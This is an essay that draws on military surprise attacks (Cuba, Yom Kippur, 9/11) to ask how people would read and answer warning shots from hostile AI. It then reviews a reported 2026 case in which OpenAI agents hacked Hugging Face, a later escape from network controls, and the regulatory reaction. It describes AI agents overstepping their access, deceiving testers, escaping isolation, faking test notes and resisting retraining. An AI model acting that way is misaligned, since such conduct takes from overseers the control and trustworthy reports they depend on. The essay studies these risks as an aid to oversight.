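SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes Wohlstetter's remark that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision", and Schelling's observation that people can't rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Americans in Hawaii had enough evidence to justify dispersing their aircraft and looking more closely at the radar, but not enough to feel certain, and they didn't ask which precautions were worth taking anyway.

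### Cuba, 1962: found in time

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. *Deception*, a 1972 talk by the American warning specialists Davis and Grabo, describes the cover story as simple and very well executed. Moscow lied about what the ships carried and kept the plan so secret that no specific detail leaked. Davis and Grabo point out that Moscow's denials were believable partly because it rarely told a president a direct lie.

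American analysts concluded on 19 September 1962 that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't risk putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed, because he couldn't see why else it was installing so many anti-aircraft missiles there. But for about five weeks American spy planes avoided flying directly over western Cuba, because officials feared the political trouble if Cuba shot one down.

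A plane finally photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy heard about them two days later. He kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. Many of them, and at first Kennedy himself, favoured air strikes, but he settled on a naval blockade and announced it on 22 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

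This warning was usable because the photographs were hard to explain innocently and most of the missiles weren't ready. A president could also order a blockade within days and lift it later. The crisis in Cuba resembles the discovery of an AI system halfway through its preparations, and the blockade resembles an emergency halt to training, which governments could reverse if the danger proved smaller than they feared.

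The time also gave the Americans a chance to think. They believed Cuba had about 10,000 Soviet troops, but it had more than 40,000, along with short-range nuclear weapons they didn't know about. If Kennedy had bombed and invaded in the first few days, he might have started a nuclear war. A fast response to an AI could go wrong in a similar way if people were mistaken about where its copies were or what it controlled.

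### Israel expects a weak enemy to wait

Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. Four-fifths of its army were reservists, so its defence depended on enough warning to call them up. Brookings' *Enigma* reports that the defence plan required at least two days' warning, and that in 1972 military intelligence had promised five or six.

The intelligence officers were confident because they believed that Egypt would not attack until it had bombers and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They called this "the concept". Much of it came from an excellent spy, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president. In effect, they assumed that a weaker enemy would wait until it was strong, as many people expect a hostile AI to do.

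But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, didn't need to win the war. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) shows that American analysts had even reported his reasoning that some fighting would bring the superpowers into negotiations over the lost land. Yet they kept concluding that he wouldn't attack, because he would lose. On the day of the attack, the CIA listed the Egyptian build-up and the evacuation of Soviet families in a bulletin, but still judged that starting a war made little sense for Sadat.

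Roger Merrick, a State Department analyst, did not make this mistake. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*, he wrote in May 1973, five months before the war began, that war within six months was more likely than not unless the United States offered a credible peace initiative.

Sadat's attack weakens the argument that a planning adversary always waits for decisive capability. An AI might also start a fight it couldn't win if it wanted a concession, such as a promise not to retrain it. However, an AI that people could delete would have much less hope of surviving a limited defeat than Sadat had of staying in power after one.

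On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Senior officers dismissed the warning as vague, but the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, sent reinforcements, and in the following days the number of tanks on the Golan rose from 77 to 177. Syria attacked with about 1,400. Gat thinks these reinforcements and the earlier move of a reserve brigade closer to the front saved the Golan Heights.

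Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Marwan's final warning reached Meir at 03:50 on 6 October. At 08:05 her advisers were still arguing about how many reservists to call up. She chose the larger number, but decided against striking first because Israel would need American help and must not look like the aggressor. Her ministers expected the war to start at 18:00 and were discussing it when the sirens sounded at 14:00.

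The reserves therefore had about ten hours to mobilize instead of two days. Israel recovered and pushed both armies back, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died, in a country of little more than three million people.

### What false alarms cost

Gat repeats a story that Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, later told in his own defense. A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue parrot predicts peace. After thousands of peaceful days, everybody believes the blue parrot.

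The story leaves out how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose mobilising does 1 unit of harm, and an attack does 20 units more if the army is unready. Mobilising is then worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above 1 in 20. A government that follows this rule should expect as many as 19 false alarms for every real one, and shouldn't count them as failures.

False alarms should still reduce trust in whoever raised them. A new source might be well informed, so that half of their warnings come true, or badly informed, so that only one in twenty does. If both are equally likely at first, the source's first warning implies a 28% chance of war. After two false alarms, a third warning implies about 15%, which is about half as much but still three times the level at which mobilising makes sense.

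Historians often use Israel's experience in the spring of 1973 as the standard example of people losing trust in warnings too quickly. Israel had already received reports in November 1972 that Sadat would open fire at the end of December. He dropped the plan, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* reports that Zeira told ministers on 24 April 1973 about new warnings that war might come within a month. In the usual account, Israel called up reservists at great expense, nothing happened, and its leaders were reluctant to call them up again in the autumn.

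*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes nearly all of this. It argues from minutes taken at the time that Israel's leaders never thought war was imminent that spring, and that they called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade. It also finds that the government told the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer, which was almost exactly right, but that people ignored the instruction when it mattered.

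If the minutes are a good guide, the spring of 1973 is a better example of a correct warning whose effect faded within a few months than of an expensive false alarm. The preparations were also useful, since the reserve brigade that helped save the Golan had moved forward during that spring's alert.

Small precautions partly solve the problem. If sending one extra brigade means a loss of 0.1 and would prevent half of the damage from a surprise attack, it is worth doing at a 1% chance of war. Companies and governments could likewise respond to ambiguous signs of AI hostility by cutting off some agents' internet access or saving extra records, and keep a full shutdown for stronger evidence.

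### Why attacks succeed despite warning

Betts finds that the victims of surprise attacks usually had plenty of warning, and he blames their leaders' failure to react more than poor intelligence. Leaders and commanders can fail in several ways even after the evidence arrives. Stalin feared that preparations would provoke the attack. According to Gat, Israeli tanks near the Suez Canal stayed back on the last morning before the attack for the same reason. Meir had to consider her American ally, and the commanders in Hawaii prepared for the wrong kind of attack.

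An attacker can also disguise preparations for an attack as routine activity. In 1968 the Soviet Union announced military exercises as cover for its invasion of Czechoslovakia. Analysts believed the announcements because earlier ones had always been true. Davis and Grabo add that some analysts kept writing about the exercises as real after the invasion.

With a weak AI, fear of falling behind another company or country may well matter more than fear of provoking the enemy. Hostile activity disguised as routine seems an even greater danger with AI than with armies, since agents run commands, copy files and request passwords all day as part of their work.

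### Counting surprise attacks

The best-known systematic evidence comes from Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969). Whaley looked for every case from 1914 to 1968 in which surprise or deception featured at the start of a war, campaign or major battle. He found 68 cases large enough to call strategic, in 16 wars. The victim was surprised in 61 of these cases, and the attacker used deception in 57.

Whaley found at least some fairly specific warning in every case. According to the summary of his results that introduces Davis and Grabo's talk, secrecy alone accounted for only four of the 61 strategic surprises, while deception was a main or significant cause of 82%. Attackers seldom hid everything, but they could often mislead people about what they had seen. A hostile AI might do the same by writing notes about test scores.

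Surprise also helped attackers a great deal. In the same summary, attackers lost one of 50 battles that began with intense surprise and 30 of 50 that began without it. Better planning and better armies probably explain some of that difference, since they make both surprise and victory more likely.

Whaley's dates also help explain false alarms. The attackers postponed 34 of the 64 strategic operations that had a planned date, three of them at least 16 times. A spy who correctly reports the planned date of an attack therefore has a good chance of seeming wrong when that day comes.

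Whaley's list contains only operations with surprise, deception or both, so it leaves out any operation where the attacker relied on secrecy alone and the defender found out. The figure of 61 out of 68 therefore doesn't mean that surprise attacks work 90% of the time. Whaley also collected 53 examples with neither surprise nor deception for comparison, but they aren't a full count.

Gat lists 13 wars of the 20th century that began with an attempted strategic surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He says that the list is complete and that all 13 attempts succeeded. The list is probably incomplete. On 3 December 1971, for instance, Pakistan opened a war with air strikes on Indian airfields, but India was expecting an attack and had sheltered its aircraft, so the strikes did little damage. Even with a few such failures added, the success rate would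 still be very high.

### The wars that nobody fought

A more serious problem is that such lists can omit attacks that were called off because the defender had warning. Suppose 100 surprise attacks are planned. In 60 cases the defender finds out and prepares, and the attacker calls off 55 of those. Historians then see 45 attacks, 40 of which surprised the victim, and might conclude that warning fails 89% of the time, even though it prevented 55 of the 100 planned attacks.

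Gat considers this objection and still finds an unbroken run of successes astonishing, even if attackers wait for a good moment. But an attacker who always waits until the defender relaxes will produce that run. In its introduction to an interview with Betts, War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, claims instead that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones. It gives no count, and counting them would be difficult.

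A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm. Sadat cancelled a plan to attack Israel in December 1972. If he dropped it because he saw that Israel was alert, the warning prevented a war, but if he was bluffing, it was a false alarm. The two would have looked the same from Israel, and officials who mistake prevention for a false alarm will trust the next warning less. It is similarly unclear whether the warning from Russia's troop build-up near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 was a false alarm.

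Historians can sometimes learn from an attacker's files whether it planned an attack and then held back. German records show that Hitler prepared to invade Britain in 1940 and postponed the invasion after his air force failed to defeat the British one. An AI developer has its own system's records from the start, so it could count the attacks that a model considered and abandoned, as long as the model writes down its reasoning honestly. Without such a count, both sides of the AI dispute can cite a year without attacks as evidence for their view.

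### Adversaries that are not states

The defenders in these five cases were organisations run by people, and so are the companies and governments that would face a hostile AI. Lessons about how defenders behave should therefore carry over fairly well. Officials will still receive more reports than they can read, worry about the consequences of false alarms, and prefer to wait until they are sure.

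Lessons about attackers apply less well to AI. Japan and Egypt attacked despite being weaker because their leaders cared about national decline and lost territory, and nobody knows whether an AI would have comparable concerns. States also have to move armies. Gat notes that the lightly armed Hamas force that attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 didn't have to gather at the border as the Egyptian and Syrian armies did. Israeli intelligence watched Hamas fighters rehearse a mass crossing, partly on television, but thought the exercises were meant to keep up morale. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* treats surprises by non-state groups as a distinct and growing problem.

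Groups like these are also better examples of a very weak attacker that strikes early. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in August 1998, killing 224 people, and an American warship in October 2000, killing 17. Neither attack could have defeated the United States. The American government responded to the first with cruise missiles and criminal charges, but it didn't secure aircraft cockpits. In September 2001, about three years after the embassy bombings gave warning, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people.

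The passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 did better with much less time. They learned by telephone that hijackers had flown other planes into buildings, and they fought back 71 minutes after the first crash. Everyone on board died, but the plane never reached its target. SKMurphy thinks the passengers fought back because the earlier crashes showed them that this wasn't an ordinary hijacking. They also had no committee to persuade and nothing to gain by waiting, which is rarely true of a government or a company.

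War on the Rocks' *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise* points out that no state has yet launched the kind of surprise cyberattack that strategists fear most, though cyberattacks might seem even closer to what a hostile AI would do. An attacker might also start with a small cyberattack to see how seriously the victim takes it.

Even a weak attack that fails can make the attacker more dangerous. In November 1923 Hitler, who then led a small party, tried to seize power in Munich, and the police stopped him within a day. He was sentenced to five years in prison but served only about nine months. He concluded that he would have to gain power legally, and became chancellor nine years after the failed coup. Developers can delete an AI that attacks too early, so it could not learn from its own failure as Hitler did. But later systems may well read about that failure, as OpenAI's agents had read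 the paper about their own test.

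## Would governments and companies act on the warning?

The Bavarian authorities knew that Hitler had led the 1923 putsch against them, but sympathetic judges still gave him a light sentence. Fewer judges would sympathise with a hostile AI, but people who recognised its first attack in time could still respond too weakly or in the wrong way.

### The case for a forceful response

Rival governments might cooperate against an AI that had openly attacked people, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany, because nearly everyone would lose if a hostile AI took power. American and Chinese officials disagree about a great deal, but none of them wants an AI to overthrow their government. Countries have less reason to cooperate on climate change, because a country that burns coal keeps the cheap electricity and shares the damage with everyone else.

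Sceptics often reply that governments did little to prevent the next pandemic even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. The online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that the comparison fails because most people saw the pandemic as a natural event, whereas an accident at a company gives the public somebody to blame. According to the essay, regulation after Three Mile Island made new American nuclear plants too expensive to build, and politicians would be at least as harsh with a big technology company whose AI killed millions. It expects a response like the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States created new agencies, increased intelligence budgets and invaded Iraq, which had not been involved in the attacks.

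The Three Mile Island comparison overstates the accident's effect, because utilities had already cancelled plants before it happened, but the point about blame seems right. It applies well to a hostile AI, because the company that built it would be identifiable.

One optimist has estimated the response if an AI unmistakably killed a million people in or near a rich country. They gave a better than 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would stop for at least a month, and a better than 50% chance that it would stop for a year. These are guesses about a very severe disaster, and even a one-year halt would end six months before a law that took 18 months to take effect.

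One reader of the essay agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought weaker AIs were more likely to cause small disasters, which might change very little. Another observed that nuclear regulation fell on power stations and largely spared nuclear weapons. Similarly, a government might stop ordinary people from buying powerful chips while the leading AI laboratories carry on. A third reader doubted that any single event could turn a world that handles AI badly into one that handles it well. This reader thought that if a warning did seem to have that effect, the world must already have been close to handling AI well.

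### How people could learn the wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares expect any disaster that people survive to come from a much weaker system than the one they fear. People can then blame whatever was peculiar to that system. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger is bad people, and ask for permission to rush ahead with AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might argue that the model was too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution is to build a smarter one.

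Both replies could be partly right. Better defences would save lives after such an attack, and would lengthen the warning window if they improved quickly enough. But building them is the wrong response if it replaces work on the problem of AI attacking on its own initiative, or if companies build them from models they have no good reason to trust.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite COVID-19 but focus on laboratory safety. They argue that even a small chance that a laboratory leak started the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest virus research, but most of that research was still going on around the world in August 2025. They fear that the issue is harder to deal with now that it has become political.

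Their more hopeful precedent is the Iraq war. After the 11 September attacks, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and saw an opportunity. A small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, if people in several governments had prepared for one. Both they and the more optimistic essay expect that a shocked government might act forcefully but choose its target badly. They disagree about whether its response would still be useful.

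Engineers could also fail to learn the technical lesson. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe. Six of the seven missions it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

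The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against that complaint. OpenAI blamed it on four habits: cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It reviewed the model's training and found that two of these habits had become more common as training went on. It is now training models to stop and ask when a task is broken. This was a more serious investigation than Yudkowsky and Soares had come to expect, but OpenAI has only roughly located the problem and still can't identify its exact cause.

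### How alarming an attack has to be

By one strict test, a warning shot is convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. No event has come close to meeting that test. One researcher, asked what would change their mind about the danger, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre, by which point it might well be too late. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. That is a fair step towards controlling a data centre, but Congress is still not close to voting to halt AI development.

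The test is clear, but it is probably too strict as a condition for useful action, because a president can sign an emergency order, and a judge can forbid a company to run a system, without the support of most policymakers. It is also too lenient in one way, since most of the world's policymakers could want a halt and still fail to agree on who should stop first.

The kind of event matters as well as its size. The July attack surprised even specialists, and nobody disputed that AI had carried it out. But it killed no one, caused no blackouts, and involved stolen passwords, which are hard to show on film. The 2021 criminal attack on the Colonial Pipeline company involved no AI agents, but it made a much deeper impression on Americans because drivers had to queue for petrol.

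Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to AIs trying to escape, so that each slightly more competent attempt is no longer news. By that argument, a second attack on the scale of July's will get less attention than the first, unless it does something visibly worse.

### Why developers might race anyway

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan argues that executives and officials might keep racing even if the warning convinced them all that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than they had thought.

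Tan's model has two developers, which could be companies or countries. One of them, the leader, is first to deploy an AI with general human-level abilities, at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each developer D. In the simplest version, the follower spends nothing and wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe. Their expected results are

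leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The advantage of going first is the difference between the two, πV − I. The catastrophe appears in both lines, so D cancels.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 20 and the chance of safety is 0.8. Both developers at first think they would each lose 200 in a catastrophe, but a warning shot convinces them that they would each lose 1,000.

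| | Before the warning (D = 200) | After the warning (D = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 20 | −140 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −40 | −200 |
| Advantage of going first | 60 | 60 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

After the warning, both developers would be better off if neither deployed. But if each is sure that the other will deploy, each would rather deploy and lose 140 than hold back and lose 200. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, the warning widens it from 25–75 to 25–275. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that holds back can expect to survive if its rival also holds back.

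The warning can even speed up the race. Suppose each developer believes that its own AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. Going first now also keeps the more dangerous AI from being deployed. The advantage of going first rises from 80 before the warning to 160 after it. The developers who worry most about catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they think their own AI is safer than their rivals'. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several AI companies' leaders.

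### What could break the deadlock

D cancels only because the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might hold back, waiting might avoid the catastrophe altogether. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys anyway. Waiting is then worth −(1 − π)Dq. Before the warning, deploying first is worth 20, so it always beats waiting. After the warning, deploying first is worth −140 and waiting is worth −200q, so waiting is better whenever q is below 0.7. Each developer would therefore do better to wait if it thought the other had more than a 30% chance of holding back.

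Tan excludes this possibility by assuming that the race is already under way and that rivals accelerate by default. He contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm of an unsafe AI exceeds the gain from going first. Which model fits depends on how confident each side is that the other won't stop, and inspections could change that. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rival was far behind, though monitoring might also set off a sprint near the end of the race.

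A failed attack by a hostile AI would raise D, but it would also be direct evidence about π, the chance that developers can keep their AI safe, and π doesn't cancel out. If both developers lowered their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, the advantage of going first would fall from 60 to 20. Below 0.2, it would disappear. An estimate that low would require a severe loss of confidence, and a proud developer might lower its estimate only for the other company's AI.

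Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful for ordinary business. AI companies sell competing models of similar quality, and downloadable models catch up within about a year. If the follower received 40% of the prize in this example, going first would be slightly worse than following. The assumption fits a contest for military dominance better, and governments that believe they are in such a contest may act as though the winner takes everything.

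The basic model has no regulator, but Tan then adds one that penalizes only the leader if its AI proves unsafe. In the example, a penalty of 300 removes the whole advantage of going first. The leader would have to pay before deployment, since nobody could collect the money after an extinction. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D would make private decisions match the two developers' joint interests, but he admits nobody could pay that much. Smaller penalties would still help. So would an agreement to share the profits of safe AI, because it would make coming second less frightening.

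### OpenAI slows down

The response to the Hugging Face attack is a small test of these arguments. The table separates what people announced from what anyone can enforce.

| Response in 2026 | Who can enforce it | Position on 5 December | Part the attack played |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new safeguards, from July | Only OpenAI | Largely in use | Main cause, along with a more capable model |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Only OpenAI | A successor came out in November | Probably indirect |
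| White House Accord, 29 September | Nobody | Signed, with its first deadline on 31 December | Probably influenced one clause |
| Three proposals in Congress | The government, if they pass | None is law | Uncertain, but likely for some provisions |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | A court, if the state wins | Pending | Direct cause |

OpenAI did the most. On 18 August, four weeks after admitting its part in the attack, it said it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

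OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more powerful models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* puts the extra computing at about 20% of the amount being monitored, which is a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors. But some of the improvement was overdue, because OpenAI already monitored many of its models this way and hadn't done so in the July tests. It estimates that its August system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

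Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another Hugging Face. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might be extremely good at hacking, so some of the delay would probably have happened without the attack.

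On 20 September, soon after the new safeguards were introduced, a research model in training that was supposed to be offline got round the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's new rule gave staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert was false or else pause the activity. If this alert counted as severe, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

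Even so, this was much better than the response to the alert in June. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But a model had escaped its isolation again, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

Eight days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that major developers rarely hold back a model on safety grounds.

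The immediate cause of the delay was the model's own test results. The attack probably made OpenAI less willing to overlook them, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter alignment requirements that the company has introduced since July. The delay was also short, as the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

On a simple reading of Tan's model, OpenAI would not have slowed down while its rivals were free to continue. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes the situation that a leader in the model fears. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had private reasons to be careful. Its own network had been attacked, its reputation had suffered, and it could expect lawsuits. These harms work like Tan's penalty because they fall on the company whose AI misbehaved and not on its rivals.

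A useful response is more likely after an attack that people can trace to one developer, but the other developers will probably learn less from it. In September, Anthropic's leadership called for slower development across the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. A public appeal doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, however.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 80 days after the break-in, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee everything.

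The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this wording to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, the last of which had reported four cases of its own. The Hugging Face attack was the most famous of these incidents, so it probably influenced the clause, but it wasn't the only reason for the wording.

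The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an undemanding auditor, unless the other companies objected.

None of the Accord's deadlines has arrived. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. 31 January is 204 days after the break-in, which is enough time for about 1.7 doublings of AI capability if it doubles every four months.

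It isn't clear that the attack made federal policy any stricter. In June, before the attack, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as an apparent move in the other direction, towards self-policing. A federal task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February.

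### Congress, the courts and the public

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

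A rule about releases wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it. The government's June scheme also fails to cover models that companies don't plan to release.

The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, fits the attack much better. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might have noticed the warning signs in May and June. It would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face. This liability is close to Tan's penalty. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. But the proposal is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If capability doubles every four months, it would double four or five times in those 18 months alone.

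California has gone further than Congress. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit doesn't require OpenAI to change anything until a court rules or the company settles, which could take years. Still, the prospect of paying damages can influence a company long before a verdict, and other developers will be watching whether OpenAI has to pay, and how much.

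The public seems to want more caution. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The attack's effect on that opinion is hard to judge because other events had also drawn attention to the risk, such as the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September and his warning that AI could cause human extinction. People who think AI is moving too fast may also vote on other issues, such as food prices, so a majority in a poll puts only modest pressure on Congress.

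### Whether the response matched the event

The response was large relative to the damage. OpenAI delayed its largest training run, and the attack contributed to an agreement that six company leaders signed with the president. Yudkowsky and Soares called the reaction to earlier warning signs "a collective shrug", but that phrase would not fairly describe the months since July.

But the danger was greater than the damage suggested, because the attack showed how readily such agents seize other people's computers and how carelessly a leading AI company watched them. Given that evidence, the response was too small. Almost five months later, Congress still hadn't given the government the power to stop a dangerous training run. The most substantial changes were inside OpenAI, which could reverse them if a competitor pulled ahead.

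Five months is a short time for a legislature, and a hasty law could have been a bad one. But some of the missing steps would have been quick. The White House could have asked the six companies to hire auditors within one month of signing the Accord instead of three. It could also have asked every developer to switch on the kind of monitoring that OpenAI had neglected, and to report by a fixed date that the monitoring was running.
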